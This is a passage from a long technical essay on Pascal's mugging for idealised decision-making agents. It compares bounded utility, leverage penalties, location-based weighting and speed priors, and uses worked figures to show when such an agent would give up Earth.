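Limiting utility can change an agent's choices even if it keeps outcomes in the same order, because expected utility also depends on how far apart their values are. Suppose three outcomes have values of 0, 1 and 3. An even chance of 3 or 0 has an expected value of 1.5, so the agent prefers it to a sure 1. If the limit changes the three values to 0, 0.5 and 0.75, the gamble is worth 0.375 and the sure thing 0.5, so the agent prefers the sure thing. Every choice between gambles is sure to stay the same only if the change multiplies all values by the same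 positive number, adds a constant to them, or does both.

The result also depends on the units of f. If the unit is one life, Earth scores 8,000,000,000/8,000,000,001, and the agent would refuse any gamble with more than about a one in 8 billion chance of losing it. If the unit is 10^80 lives, Earth scores 8 × 10^(−71). The choice of unit doesn't affect what an unbounded agent chooses, but here it fixes H. Compressing the utility scale is a legitimate way to construct a bounded agent, but the new agent has different values, which need their own defence.

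### Letting utility grow only as fast as complexity

Another idea, similar to de Blanc's proposal to value perceptions by their complexity, is to leave utility unbounded but make it grow no faster than complexity. An outcome that takes k bits to describe would be worth k and have a probability of about 2^(−k), so it would add about k/2^k to expected utility. The series 1/2 + 2/4 + 3/8 + 4/16 + … sums to only 2.

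This sum includes just one outcome of each length. Many outcomes can have a complexity of k, and their combined probability is much greater than 2^(−k). Tadaki (2008), in *The Tsallis entropy and the Shannon entropy of a universal probability*, proved that the full sum is infinite by showing that every universal prior has infinite Shannon entropy. Shannon entropy is the average of log₂(1/p) over all outcomes, where p is the probability of each outcome. Under a universal prior, log₂(1/p) differs from the outcome's Kolmogorov complexity by at most a constant, so the average complexity is infinite too.

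The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the sum had a finite value d. Dividing every term by d would give a second set of probabilities that a computer could approximate from below. For any such set, there is a constant c such that a universal prior gives every outcome at least 1/c times the probability it has in that set. But in the second set, an outcome of complexity k has k/d times its universal probability, and k/d exceeds c once k is large enough.

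Slower growth doesn't help, because Tadaki's theorem also covers the logarithm of k, the logarithm of that logarithm, and similar functions, all rounded to whole numbers, as long as a computer can calculate them and they have no upper limit.

Complexity is a strange measure of value in any case. A randomly chosen number with a million digits is far more complex than 3↑↑↑↑3, though far smaller. An agent that valued a population by the complexity of its size would therefore prefer the million-digit number of people to 3↑↑↑↑3 people.

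### Indifference near the bound

The most common complaint about bounded utility is that extra lives come to matter less and less. *Uncommon Utilitarianism #3*, which defends bounded utility functions, says they have a maximum and a minimum value. If utility stopped rising at ten billion lives, and ten billion people already lived on other planets, Earth's people would add nothing to it. Under the formula n/(n + H), where n is the number of lives and H is a constant, each extra life always adds something, but the amount soon becomes minute. With H = 10^10 and 10^20 lives elsewhere, all of Earth adds about 8 × 10^(−21).

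The agent also becomes extremely cautious about what it already has. If it has secured 10^20 lives, its utility is within one ten-billionth of the maximum. It would refuse any gamble with more than a one in ten billion chance of losing them all, even if every other outcome gave it 3↑↑↑↑3 lives. The philosophers Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas call this kind of caution "timidity".

Defenders reply that an agent's concern for others need not rise in proportion to their number. People's reluctance to pay the stranger may be evidence that their concern doesn't. This is plausible as a description of people, but it has uncomfortable implications. One LessWrong contributor imagined 3↑↑↑↑3 people being tortured, and an agent who could save 1,000 of them by getting off a comfortable couch to press a button. If the total badness of torture has a limit, saving 1,000 people out of so many barely changes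 it, and the agent may prefer to stay on the couch.

The contributor proposed looking only at the difference between the two options, which is 1,000 people, and applying the bounded scale to that. This works for a single choice between two options, but it can make an agent's preferences go round in a circle. Suppose three states of the world are equally likely, and three policies save the following numbers of lives, in units of ten billion:

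| Policy | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| B | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| C | 3 | 1 | 2 |

B saves one unit more than A in two states and two units fewer in the third. With H = 10^10, a difference of one unit scores 1/2 and a difference of two units scores 2/3, so B beats A by 1/2 + 1/2 − 2/3 = 1/3. By the same calculation, C beats B and A beats C, so the agent has no best policy, even though all three offer the same chances of saving one, two or three units.

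### How lives elsewhere affect the gamble

The figures in the first table assumed that nobody lives anywhere but on Earth. If b people live elsewhere and survive whatever the agent does, the gamble needs a probability of only

8 billion / (b + 8 billion + H).

With H = 10^10 and 10^80 lives elsewhere, this is about 8 × 10^(−71), which is no better than the figure for H = 10^80. The lives elsewhere already bring utility nearly to its maximum, which reduces the value of Earth even more than it reduces the value of the vast payoff.

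A bounded scale with a different shape avoids this, so the shape can matter as much as the limit. If utility is 1 − e^(−n/H), the lives elsewhere reduce the value of Earth and of the payoff by the same factor. With H = 10^10, the agent then takes the gamble only if the probability of the payoff is above about 0.55, however many people live elsewhere.

An agent is unlikely to know how many people live elsewhere, and on either scale Earth matters most if there are few of them. Suppose the agent uses n/(n + H) with H = 10^10 and is almost certain that 10^80 people live elsewhere. The stranger offers a one in 10^60 chance of a vast payoff in exchange for Earth. If those people exist, accepting is better than refusing, but the expected gain in utility is only about 10^(−130). If Earth is alone, accepting would lose 0.44. The agent therefore refuses if it gives that possibility a probability of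 more than about 2 × 10^(−130), even though it is almost certain that Earth is not alone.

### Muggings aimed at bounded agents

In 2012, contributors to LessWrong adapted the mugging to agents with bounded utility. One suggestion was to mug the agent when it had almost reached its maximum utility. Promising such an agent more lives would have little effect, but threatening the lives it already counts on could work very well.

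Suppose again that H is 10^10 and that the agent is certain that 10^80 people live elsewhere. A stranger threatens to destroy everyone everywhere unless the agent gives up Earth. Losing everyone would lower the agent's utility by almost its full range, whereas losing Earth would lower it by about 8 × 10^(−141). The agent therefore gives up Earth if this reduces the risk to everyone else by more than 8 × 10^(−141), so the stranger's story can be up to about 465 bits long. The bound makes Earth less safe against this threat, because an agent that counted all lives equally would give in only if the reduction were greater than 8 × 10^(−71), which limits the story to about 233 bits.

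Doubt about the population helps here too, but not enough. If the agent assigns a probability of one in 10^100 to Earth being alone, the stranger must offer to reduce the risk by about 4 × 10^(−101), which is still far less than the unbounded agent would require. A million-bit story would persuade neither agent, so the threat is dangerous only if the stranger can describe a much more ordinary way to destroy everyone.

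### Uncertainty about the bound

An agent might also be unsure what its own bound is. Critics argue that even with good evidence for a low bound, there will be some chance that the true bound is much higher or doesn't exist, and the stranger can exploit that chance just by raising his offer. The usual reply is that an agent unsure which of several utility functions is right can average them, weighted by their probabilities, and only the average needs a bound.

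How well this protects Earth depends on how the agent compares the scales. Suppose it is 99 per cent sure that H is 10^10 and gives the remaining 1 per cent to 10^80. If both scales run from 0 to 1, the average value of Earth is still about 0.44, and the gamble needs about the same probability as before. But the 1 per cent of doubt removes nearly all the protection if the agent thinks instead that the first life saved is worth the same on both scales, so that they differ only in how soon they level off. The higher scale then has a maximum 10^70 times as large as the lower one. Measured in first lives, a vast payoff is worth 10^78 on average and Earth about 4.5 billion, so the agent would give up Earth for a probability of only about 4.5 × 10^(−69).

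On this second way of comparing scales, the average is bounded only if the probabilities of higher bounds fall quickly enough. If the agent gives a probability of 1/2 to a maximum of 10^10 lives, 1/4 to 10^100, 1/8 to 10^1,000 and so on, the average maximum is infinite, so premise 3 still holds.

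## Lowering the probability of having power over very many people

In the 2007 discussion, Robin Hanson proposed that situations in which many people suffer should have a low correlation with what any random person claims to be able to bring about. Unlike a limit on utility, this changes the agent's probabilities rather than its values, so every life still counts equally. It requires giving up premise 1, under which only the length of a hypothesis lowers its probability. Yudkowsky first took the proposal for an arbitrary penalty on large harms, then saw a reason for it, since 3↑↑↑↑3 people can't all have sole control over one another's lives.

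If a world contains one person with a button and N others whose lives depend on it, someone who knows only that they live in this world has a 1 in N + 1 chance of being the person with the button. In *Pascal's Muggle*, Yudkowsky called this reduction in probability a leverage penalty. He allowed up to ten people to share responsibility for an event, and up to ten events to settle a person's fate, so at most 100 people can be responsible for what happens to any one person. A population of P people therefore has at most 100 × P links of responsibility. Anyone who controls N people has N of those links, so at most 100 × P/N people can have that much control. The chance that a randomly chosen person is one of them is at most 100/N, whatever the size of the population. The factor of 100 amounts to less than 7 bits, and the calculations below leave it out.

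### Combining the two penalties

If a hypothesis takes K bits to describe and gives the agent control over N lives, its prior probability falls from 2^(−K) to 2^(−K)/N. Its contribution to expected utility is then

(2^(−K)/N) × N = 2^(−K).

The penalty cancels the number of lives, so each hypothesis contributes only its weight under the universal prior. These weights add up to at most 1, so the sum that diverged without the penalty is now finite. It stays finite after observations, which multiply each weight by a number no larger than 1 and then rescale all the weights by the same factor.

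In the version of Hänni's programs where the happy lives depend on the agent's choice, program m now contributes only its weight of about 2^(−C)/m², and all the programs together contribute about 1.64 × 2^(−C).

The leverage penalty must be combined with the complexity penalty. *Pascal's Muggle* imagines an agent that gives a probability of exactly 1/N to a stranger's promise to save N lives for five dollars. The offer is worth one expected life. The agent asks whether the stranger would save N/500 lives for a penny, and he agrees. The probability is now 500/N, so the agent pays a penny for one expected life, though the stranger has done nothing except talk. The expected number of lives saved, summed over all such stories, would also diverge, because a 1/N chance of N lives adds one life, a 1/(N + 1) chance of N + 1 lives adds another, and so on. The complexity penalty solves this by making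 the weights of all the stories sum to 1.

### A person whom no evidence could convince

Yudkowsky imagines a stranger who offers to save a googolplex of lives if a "Muggle", the Harry Potter books' word for someone without magic, gives him five dollars. The Muggle puts the probability that he will do it at one in a googolplex and refuses. The stranger's clothes then turn into black robes full of tiny galaxies, and a gap edged with blue fire opens in the sky. People in the next street scream, so the Muggle isn't the only one who can see it. The Muggle now accepts that the stranger has extraordinary powers but remains certain that he won't save a googolplex of people.

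Raising a probability of one in a googolplex to even odds takes more than a googol bits of evidence, which nobody could ever receive. Yudkowsky guessed that a lifetime of experience couldn't favour any claim by more than 10^(10^26) to 1. He assumed a megabit of sensory data per second for a century, with at least a one-in-a-trillion chance of error in each bit. (These assumptions actually give only about 10^(4 × 10^16) to 1.) Long before the evidence reached a googolplex to one, the Muggle would have more reason to think that their neurons had rearranged themselves by chance to fake the experience. A probability of one in a googolplex is therefore almost as hard to raise to even odds as a probability of zero.

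The penalty can also interfere with science. A few days later, a colleague at the physics institute brings the Muggle simple equations that explain dark energy and exactly fit petabytes of telescope data. If the equations are true, humanity's descendants could use dark energy for computation and create about a googolplex of people. Those people will never exist if humanity destroys itself first, so people alive today would have power over a googolplex of lives. The Muggle rejects the equations for this reason alone. The colleague suggests that her own actions might make no difference. The Muggle replies that only about 100 billion people will have lived before that future begins, so no one's share of the influence could plausibly be smaller than one in ten trillion, and dividing a googolplex by ten trillion hardly changes it.

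Yudkowsky had a similar worry in *Pascal's Mugging*. The first nuclear physicists had to calculate whether an atomic bomb could ignite the atmosphere. They couldn't skip the calculation by assuming that something so deadly must be improbable, because a physical event doesn't become less likely when its consequences are worse. This example isn't a problem for Hanson's penalty, because the penalty applies to a person's position and the numbers are small. Under the penalty, control over the few billion people then alive had a prior probability of one in a few billion, which about 31 bits of evidence would overcome. Anyone working on the first atomic bomb had far more evidence than this of being in an unusual position.

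### Humanity's own position

The same is true of much larger numbers. About 100 billion (10^11) humans have ever lived, and Yudkowsky estimates that 10^80 centuries of life could follow them. If all those humans share responsibility for that future, and up to ten events settle each future fate, the counting argument gives a prior of 10^12/10^80, or 10^(−68). That is about 2^(−226), so 226 bits of evidence overcome it. Human eyes send the brain about a million bits per second.

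The evidence must be about 10^68 times more likely for someone on the early Earth than for someone elsewhere in history. Looking around a room is enough if only 10^11 of the 10^80 centuries of life contain experiences like that. A person might also believe that they are one of only 10^4 people who make a major contribution to saving that future. Narrowing 10^11 people down to 10^4 takes only another 23 bits, so anyone who finds this belief too immodest should find it much harder to believe that they live on Earth.

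Yudkowsky warned against doubting the evidence on only one side. Someone could accept a prior of one in a million that they are important, then dismiss every reason to revise it because many people have deluded themselves about their own importance. If that person were important, they could never find out. There may be better reasons for doubt. If simulations of early Earth are common, most people who seem to live on early Earth may be in one, and their expected influence would be lower. But the leverage penalty doesn't itself imply that such simulations exist.

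No experience could be rare enough to single out someone with power over 3↑↑↑3 people, because in a world of that size, hallucinations and other accidents would repeatedly produce the same experience in people without that power. Yudkowsky accepted the consequence that almost everyone who ever believed they could help 3↑↑↑3 people would be wrong. This reasoning also lets the Muggle accept the colleague's equations while doubting that they are on the early Earth whose survival decides the future. Doubting this because of a theory of dark energy is strange, though perhaps less strange than rejecting the telescope data.

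### Responding in proportion to the evidence

A Muggle who can't believe the stranger may still have a reason to pay him. Suppose the opening in the sky is a billion times more likely if the stranger is telling the truth than if he is lying. The probability that he will save N lives rises from 1/N to 10^9/N, which is still negligible, but the expected number of lives saved is now a billion. The Muggle hands over the five dollars while still practically certain that the stranger is lying. The same would happen if the stranger had promised 3↑↑↑4 lives instead of 3↑↑↑3, because the expected number depends only on the strength of the evidence.

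Yudkowsky thought this was less stupid than ignoring the sky but found it suspiciously clever. In the Muggle's place, he would have concluded that his prior was wrong. If someone gives an event a probability of 10^(−100) and then sees evidence that favors it by 10^10 to 1, a mechanical update raises the probability to 10^(−90). He thought a sensible person would instead ask whether the evidence was weaker than it seemed, and whether the event had ever been so improbable.

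The stranger has a good answer to this. If seeing the sky open would convince someone, then the probability they give his story today must be at least the chance of seeing such a thing and being rightly convinced by it. Multiplied by 3↑↑↑3 lives, that chance is already worth more than five dollars, so they should pay without seeing the sky open. Yudkowsky admitted that refusing to pay was inconsistent, but defended it as a result of limited computing power. A mathematician, for example, may give a theorem a 50 per cent chance of being true, then see a lemma that implies it and give the two together a 90 per cent chance. Both estimates were reasonable, though a conjunction can't be more probable than one of its parts.

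An ideal Solomonoff agent can't use this defence, because it has unlimited computing power and has already worked out every consequence of its prior. When the sky opened, it would have nothing to reconsider and could only update on the evidence, so a leverage penalty would commit it to the response that made Yudkowsky uneasy.

### How much evidence it takes to give up Earth

If the agent has E bits of evidence for the stranger's story, and the story takes K extra bits to describe, the offer is worth 2^(E − K) lives, whatever number he names. Earth's 8 billion people are about 2^33 lives, so the agent gives them up only if E is greater than about K + 33. The table compares Earth with other things the agent might give up, using the earlier assumption that five dollars is worth a thousandth of a life.

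| What the agent would give up | Bits of evidence needed, ignoring complexity | Bits needed for a million-bit story |
|---|---|---|
| Five dollars | none | 999,990 |
| One life | 0 | 1,000,000 |
| Everyone now on Earth | 33 | 1,000,033 |
| 10^80 future lives | 266 | 1,000,266 |

If we ignore complexity, the agent would pay the five dollars on the stranger's word alone. It would keep Earth even after seeing the sky open, because that evidence favors the stranger's honesty by only a billion to one, or about 30 bits. It would give up Earth after one more observation that was nine times more likely if the stranger was honest.

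Combined with a leverage penalty, the complexity penalty makes Earth much safer. Without a leverage penalty, a million-bit story with 10^(10^6) victims had an expected value of about 10^698,970 lives. With one, its expected value is about 10^(−301,030) of a life, and adding victims can't increase that. Even a vast collection of stories would not outweigh Earth, because together they are worth at most one expected life if each consists of the ordinary account plus some extra bits and fits the observations equally well.

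Displays of power may never supply the missing evidence. A stranger who has the powers he claims but is lying about the victims would put on the same display, and describing him needn't take more bits than describing an honest stranger. The leverage penalty doesn't apply to him, because no vast population depends on the agent's choice. If the two descriptions are equally long, the liar remains N times more probable than the honest stranger whatever the display, and the offer is worth at most about one life. The agent might then give up five dollars, but it would need about 33 bits of evidence that the stranger is honest before it gave up Earth. A record of kept promises wouldn't easily provide this, since it takes few extra bits to describe a liar who keeps his small promises and breaks the last one.

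These figures assume the agent already knows that it controls Earth's fate. The prior probability of being in that position is about one in 8 billion, but an agent that is actually in it should easily find the 33 bits of evidence needed to offset that prior.

### Worlds that escape the penalty

The universal prior doesn't produce the leverage penalty by itself. Each program has to print the agent's observations, so a program that simulates a world of N people must specify whose observations to print. Picking out an arbitrary person takes about log₂ N bits, which lowers the probability by a factor of N, the same factor as in Hanson's argument. But a short instruction to find whoever controls everyone else's fate may be enough to pick out the person with the button, and that instruction needn't get longer as N grows.

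A participant in the 2007 discussion raised a case of this kind, in which the stranger adds that nobody else has his power and that the universe contains only one copy of the listener. The victims could also have experiences that show them they are powerless. The agent's observations then show that it isn't one of them, so the program describing this case fits those observations as well as any other. Yudkowsky had argued that this makes no difference, because across all the scenarios in which anyone has such power, nearly all minds are subject to it rather than holding it. The reply was that Solomonoff induction weights individual programs, not general classes of scenarios, and some short programs put the agent in control.

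The same critic thought that the penalty would require altering Solomonoff induction to incorporate Brandon Carter's doomsday argument. That argument is that people alive today should doubt that humanity has an enormous future, because they would then be surprisingly early among all humans. An agent with a leverage penalty therefore no longer uses the universal prior. Anyone who adopts the penalty needs a reason, beyond the wish to protect Earth, to think that the altered prior describes the world better.

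Hanson's argument also depends on the payoff being people the agent might have been. One commenter, Michael, suggested that the stranger could threaten to create a factory farm with 3↑↑↑↑↑3 pigs. If an agent could never have been a pig, being human gives it no evidence that the farm doesn't exist. Another participant imagined a single giant mind whose death would matter as much as the deaths of 3↑↑↑↑3 people.

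*Pascal's Muggle* deals with the pigs by counting causes and effects instead of people. In any finite network of events, only a tiny fraction of the events can have a unique influence on a vast number of others, whether those others involve humans, pigs or rocks. The giant mind would count as a vast number of events if its thoughts took a vast amount of computation. But an agent whose values let a single small event be worth 3↑↑↑↑3 lives would still have the original problem, because the payoff could grow without the network growing.

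A comment below that post describes a way round the penalty that uses only people. The stranger runs simulations of human civilisation one after another, and in each he makes a few people an offer. For five dollars, he will keep a speck of dust out of one person's eye in each of the next googolplex simulations. Nearly everyone refuses. The prior probability of receiving such an offer is perhaps one in a billion, yet each person who receives it can prevent a googolplex of specks. The counting argument assumes that only a few decisions settle each person's fate, but here the same person can suffer specks from an enormous number of earlier refusals. If the harm from the specks adds up without limit, the expected utility may diverge again. An agent could avoid this by bounding the utility of each single life rather than the total.

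Some readers thought the proposal was a patch over a conflict between a theory of belief and a theory of choice, and that Yudkowsky should find out which was wrong. Others asked why a problem about decisions should affect anyone's beliefs about physics. He answered by describing a reality in which the combined penalty would give the true frequencies. Suppose that every computable universe exists, each with an amount of reality equal to 2 to the power of minus its program's length, and that each universe divides its share equally among all its parts. A part of a universe with 3↑↑↑3 parts then has 1/3↑↑↑3 of that universe's share. This shows that the two penalties are consistent, at least for finite universes, but it isn't evidence that reality is like this. Yudkowsky said he was confused about the idea and described the problem as wide open.

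### Valuing people by how easy they are to locate

Wei Dai's proposal in *Pascal's Mugging* changes the values rather than the probabilities. Under the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, a person's future splits into branches of unequal weight, and the person should care more about the heavier ones. Dai extended this to everyone in every possible world. The more bits it takes to describe a person's universe and then locate them in it, the less that person counts.

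Suppose a code of n bits has weight 2^−n. The weights of the codes that locate people then add up to at most 1, as the weights of programs do, so the total value of the people in a world can't exceed the weight of the program that describes it, however many people there are. The stranger gains nothing by adding victims, since a fixed amount of value is divided among them. The same limit applies to pigs if their value is also proportional to how easily a program can locate them.

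Yudkowsky asked where this weighting came from and whether his life was losing value as the universe expanded and it took more information to locate him. Dai said it was, but everyone else's life was losing value by the same factor, so no choice would change. Yudkowsky then imagined a huge arrow in orbit pointing at him, so that a very simple program could find him by scanning the universe. It seemed absurd that the arrow would make his life more valuable. Dai admitted that this was a more serious problem, but said the arrow would raise the value of everyone nearby by almost as much.

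That reply works for choices between neighbours, but the choice about Earth is between people in very different places. Suppose a distant colony of 10,000 people is as hard to locate as Earth. An arrow that shortens the directions to the colony by 20 bits multiplies the value of its people by about a million. They are then worth more than all 8 billion people on Earth, even though their lives have not changed. An agent with these values might sacrifice Earth to save the colony, or to build the arrow.

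Dai was sceptical of the proposal too. He defended it mainly by pointing out that counting everyone equally leads to sums that don't converge, so an agent must discount people's value somehow. This gives an agent with the universal prior a good reason to look for a discount, but not to prefer one based on location. The bounded scales discussed earlier also make the sums converge, without making anyone's value depend on their location.

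### Mennen's and Mowshowitz's replies

In December 2017, Alex Mennen argued that the leverage penalty is not people's real reason for refusing the stranger, and would not be a good reason for an ideal agent to refuse him. Suppose the stranger opens the sky and then says that if his story is true, so is some unlikely claim about the ordinary world. Most people would then be more willing to bet on that claim. Someone who gave the story a probability near 1/3↑↑↑3 would ignore the tip, so Mennen concluded that hardly anyone believes the story is that improbable.

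He also rejected Yudkowsky's plan to reconsider the prior only after seeing the evidence. A person who has thought through the scene in the sky already knows how they would react to it. If they would then give the stranger a 1 in 1,000 chance of being honest, and the chance of seeing such a scene is 10^(−12), their probability today that the stranger is honest should be at least 10^(−15). Limited computing power doesn't justify waiting for the evidence, because they have already done the calculation.

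Mennen's own explanation was that people's utility is bounded. An agent that counted every life equally would gladly pay five dollars for a 10^9/3↑↑↑3 chance of saving 3↑↑↑3 people, so he took Yudkowsky's unease about that payment as a sign that Yudkowsky didn't count lives this way. He illustrated this with a choice that involves no tiny probabilities. Humanity can either become a civilisation of 10^100 happy people for certain, or take a 10 per cent chance of 10^102 happy people and a 90 per cent chance of immediate extinction. If every life counts equally, the gamble is ten times better in expectation. An agent that counts lives this way would accept the 90 per cent chance of losing Earth even with a leverage penalty, if these probabilities already include the penalty.

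Mennen's argument about ideal agents relies on updateless decision theory, in which an agent chooses the policy that looks best before it takes account of its observations. Consider a world with 3↑↑↑3 copies of the agent, where the stranger approaches one copy and kills all the others if that copy refuses to pay. The description of this world specifies which copy he approaches, so there is no random selection to justify a penalty. A policy of paying saves 3↑↑↑3 lives in that world, and Mennen argued that this outweighs the cost.

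A reader replied that under a policy of paying, every copy that meets an ordinary liar loses what it pays, and the number of those copies also grows in proportion to 3↑↑↑3. Mennen agreed that this seemed right. The objection is even stronger when the demand is for Earth rather than five dollars. Suppose that each copy lives on its own Earth, and that Mennen's world takes k more bits to describe than a world with equally many copies and only liars. If a fraction f of the copies in the second world meet a liar who demands their Earth, the number of copies cancels without any leverage penalty, and the agent should refuse whenever 2^(−k) is less than f × 8 billion. Even if only one copy in a trillion meets such a liar, 7 extra bits are enough for the agent to refuse.

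Zvi Mowshowitz, who replied two days after Mennen, also treated the problem as one about policies. He would refuse the stranger in the alley, despite giving his story a probability far above five in a googolplex, but would pay him after the sky opened. A policy of paying for words alone encourages people to lie. Robbers carry guns because people hand over money to robbers with guns, and if people also paid robbers with bananas, robbers would carry bananas. Someone who can tear open the sky has no need to lie for five dollars, so paying him doesn't encourage others to lie.

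This is good advice for a person who wants to keep their money, but one reader objected that it considers only effects in the ordinary world. Without a leverage penalty, the tiny chance that the stranger is honest outweighs those effects. If a policy of surrendering Earth on demand led liars to destroy a billion Earths, about 10^19 lives would be lost, which is negligible beside the expected payoff of the million-bit story. Mowshowitz answered that his decision is also linked to those of similar agents in other worlds, including the worlds the stranger offers to save, so the losses to liars could be just as vast.

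If the agent counts only the worlds that the stranger would save, the losses don't outweigh the gains. If liars obtain one in every thousand of those Earths, the policy loses one life for every thousand it saves. The losses can outweigh the gains only if the agent also gives enough probability to worlds that contain just as many similar agents but no honest stranger, as in the reply to Mennen.

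## Lowering the probability of long computations

The universal prior does not depend on how long a program runs, even if the program creates 3↑↑↑↑3 people. In *Pascal's Mugging*, Yudkowsky considered a prior that penalises programs for needing a lot of time or memory. He called the penalty "a hack that solves the problem" but asked whether explanations that need more computation really are less likely. As with the leverage penalty, adopting it means rejecting premise 1, and it can divide the probability of a payoff of N lives by N. However, it depends on how long a program runs rather than on who has power over whom.

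### Speed priors

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber had already proposed such a prior for other reasons in *The Speed Prior* (2002). He objected that the universal prior gives a high probability to some data that are extremely hard to compute, which doesn't fit people's idea of simplicity. He wanted the combined probability of all data that take more than n steps to compute, even by the fastest method, to be proportional to 1/n.

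*The New AI* (Schmidhuber 2003) gives a coin-tossing procedure that makes longer computations less probable. The computer starts with a time limit of one step. Each time it exceeds the limit, it tosses a coin, doubling the limit on heads and stopping for good on tails. When the program needs a new bit, the computer tosses the coin to choose it and halves the limit. Doubling the running time therefore halves a program's probability. Each extra bit divides the probability by four, because the coin has to produce the right bit and the computer also halves the limit.

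Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, show that a program of ℓ bits that runs for t steps has a weight of about 2^(−2ℓ)/t under this prior. They also define a variant that penalises length only once, with a weight of

2^(−ℓ)/t.

A 10-bit program that runs for 1,000 steps has a weight of 1 in 1,024 under the universal prior, about one in a million under the variant, and about one in a billion under Schmidhuber's original. Filan and colleagues also prove that, under the variant, the strings no program can print within t steps have a total weight of at most 1/t.

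### Why the expected number of lives is finite

Suppose computing a life takes at least one step. A program that computes N lives then runs for at least N steps, so its weight under the variant is at most 2^(−ℓ)/N. As with the leverage penalty, N cancels, so each program adds at most 2^(−ℓ) to the expected number of lives. The sum therefore converges, even with Hänni's programs included.

This works only if t includes the time spent computing people's lives. Filan and colleagues count the steps a program takes to print a string, such as the agent's observations. A program could print a lifetime of observations first and create 3↑↑↑↑3 people afterwards, and those people would add nothing to t. If the agent cares about people it will never see, the prior has to assign probabilities to whole histories of the world, and t has to include every step of computing them.

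The ordinary account of the world takes time to compute too, and this weakens the penalty on its rivals. Let T be the running time of the ordinary account. Suppose the stranger's story consists of that account, k extra bits, and N lives that take one step each. It is then 2^k × (T + N)/T times less probable than the ordinary account, so the expected number of lives at stake is about

2^(−k) × N × T/(T + N).

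If N is much smaller than T, the running time barely affects the result. If N is much larger, the result levels off at 2^(−k) × T, however many lives the stranger mentions.

Nobody knows T, but suppose it is 10^120. The million-bit story with 10^(10^6) victims, which was worth about 10^698,970 expected lives under the universal prior, is then worth at most about 10^(−300,910) of a life. To outweigh Earth's 8 billion people, a story would have to be shorter than about 366 bits. Convergence isn't enough to protect Earth, though, because if some stories are that short, all stories together could be worth as many as 10^120 expected lives, whereas the leverage penalty limited the total to one.

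The speed prior also has little effect on gambles that rely on ordinary physics. Suppose the agent can exchange Earth for a one in 10^60 chance of securing 10^80 lives, and the universe would have to last a thousand times longer than it has so far to contain them. The penalty divides the chance by about a thousand, which lowers the expected gain from 10^20 lives to 10^17, still enough for the agent to give up Earth.

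### Payoffs that need little computation

The derivation assumes that a larger payoff takes longer to compute, but whether it does depends on what the agent values. Suppose the agent cares about how happy people are, and a computer stores one being's happiness as a number. Writing a number with a million digits takes only about a million steps. If the agent accepts that number as the being's actual happiness, the being may be worth 10^(10^6) ordinary lives, and a million-bit story about it again has an expected value of about 10^698,970 lives.

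The sum over all such stories diverges. A program that writes a number made of d nines needs about 2 log₂ d bits to specify d and about d steps to write the digits. For large d, its weight shrinks roughly as 1/d³, while the payoff grows as 10^d. The program doesn't need up-arrow notation, because writing a number takes far fewer steps than counting up to it.

An agent that only counts lives can avoid this, but its choice still depends on what counts as a step. A Turing machine changes one cell of its tape at a time. Schmidhuber suggests that a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that all update together, might be computing the universe. If an update of the whole grid counts as one step, a civilisation that spreads in three dimensions can reach N lives in a time proportional to the cube root of N. Its weight falls only as 1/N^(1/3), so its contribution to expected utility grows as N^(2/3).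 The invariance theorem doesn't help, because it limits differences in program length, not in running time. To prevent this growth, a designer would have to count each cell's update as a separate step.

### Galaxies on a painted backdrop

Yudkowsky objected mainly to the other beliefs such a prior would give an agent. A coarse simulation of one human mind takes exponentially less computation than real quantum physics, so the agent might conclude that its experiences come from such a simulation. It might also decide that the galaxies are tiny lights on a painted backdrop, which would take less memory than real galaxies.

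Under the variant, a program that runs 2^b times faster than another is equally probable if it is b bits longer. Suppose computing real physics takes 10^120 steps, and computing a fake world with the same observations takes 10^30. The fake world is more probable unless its program is at least 299 bits longer. Schmidhuber's original prior penalises length twice, which lowers this figure to about 150 bits.

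This could be worse for Earth than the mugging. Suppose the fake contains nobody except the agent and is 200 bits longer than real physics. Under the variant, the fake is still about 6 × 10^29 times as probable as real physics, so the expected number of people on Earth is about 10^(−20). The agent would then sacrifice Earth for a trivial benefit to itself, even without a stranger's promise.

Defenders can reply that 299 bits is only about 37 characters of text. A program that simulates an adult mind directly has to specify that mind's structure and memories, whereas a program for physics can let them develop from a simple starting state. A simulated backdrop also has to match new observations. If every new telescope image takes a few extra bits to fake, the fake becomes less probable than real physics after at most a few hundred images.

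The reply is less convincing against a fake that uses the real laws of physics but computes details only where someone is looking. Such a program needs rules about what to skip, perhaps a few thousand bits long, but no extra bits for each image. Whether this shortcut is more probable than the full calculation depends on how slow the full calculation is. If each extra particle doubles the time it takes to simulate a quantum system, a million particles give the shortcut an advantage of about a million bits. The agent would then be nearly certain that it lived in the fake. Earth's people would still matter to the agent if the program had to compute their minds to make them behave convincingly, but not if it could imitate their behaviour with less computation.

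Schmidhuber accepts that the speed prior has unusual consequences for physics. Assuming that a deterministic program computes the universe, he predicts that large quantum computers will not work well because they would need too many resources. He also predicts that events that look random, such as neutron decay, follow a fast algorithm that nobody has discovered. His third prediction is that the universe has at most a 2^(−n) chance of lasting 2^n times longer than it already has. A large quantum computer that worked as intended would be strong evidence against his prior. The claim about randomness is harder to refute, since failure to find the algorithm may only mean that people haven't searched long enough.

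On the website Serious Science, Schmidhuber defends the speed prior by pointing out that most of the data on a person's computer take only microseconds to compute. This is a fair point about personal computers, which have limited power and impatient users. It supports the speed prior as a theory of the universe only if whatever produces the universe has similar limits. Yudkowsky asked whether there is any reason to believe that.

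### How well speed priors predict

If a 1,000-bit program produces a sequence, Solomonoff induction makes at most about 1,386 errors in predicting it, however long the sequence is. Filan and colleagues prove a weaker guarantee for their variant, which gives a program less weight the longer it runs. The guarantee applies to sequences whose first n digits take a polynomial number of steps to compute, such as n³. It limits errors to twice the natural logarithm of 1 divided by the program's weight, so the limit rises slowly with running time. For a 1,000-bit program that takes n³ steps, the limit is about 1,510 errors in the first billion digits. If the program took 2^n steps, the limit would be greater than n, the number of digits predicted, and so would guarantee nothing.

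Filan and colleagues also prove a bound on the variant's loss for partly random data whose probabilities a computer can estimate in polynomial time. After n predictions, the variant's expected loss exceeds that of someone who knows the true probabilities by at most a constant multiple of √(n log n). They couldn't prove this bound for Schmidhuber's original prior and suspected that it was false.

These guarantees don't apply to a world whose physics takes exponential time to compute, and shortcuts have the greatest advantage in such a world. Accurate predictions wouldn't protect Earth either, because a fake world without Earth's 8 billion people can produce the same observations as the real one.

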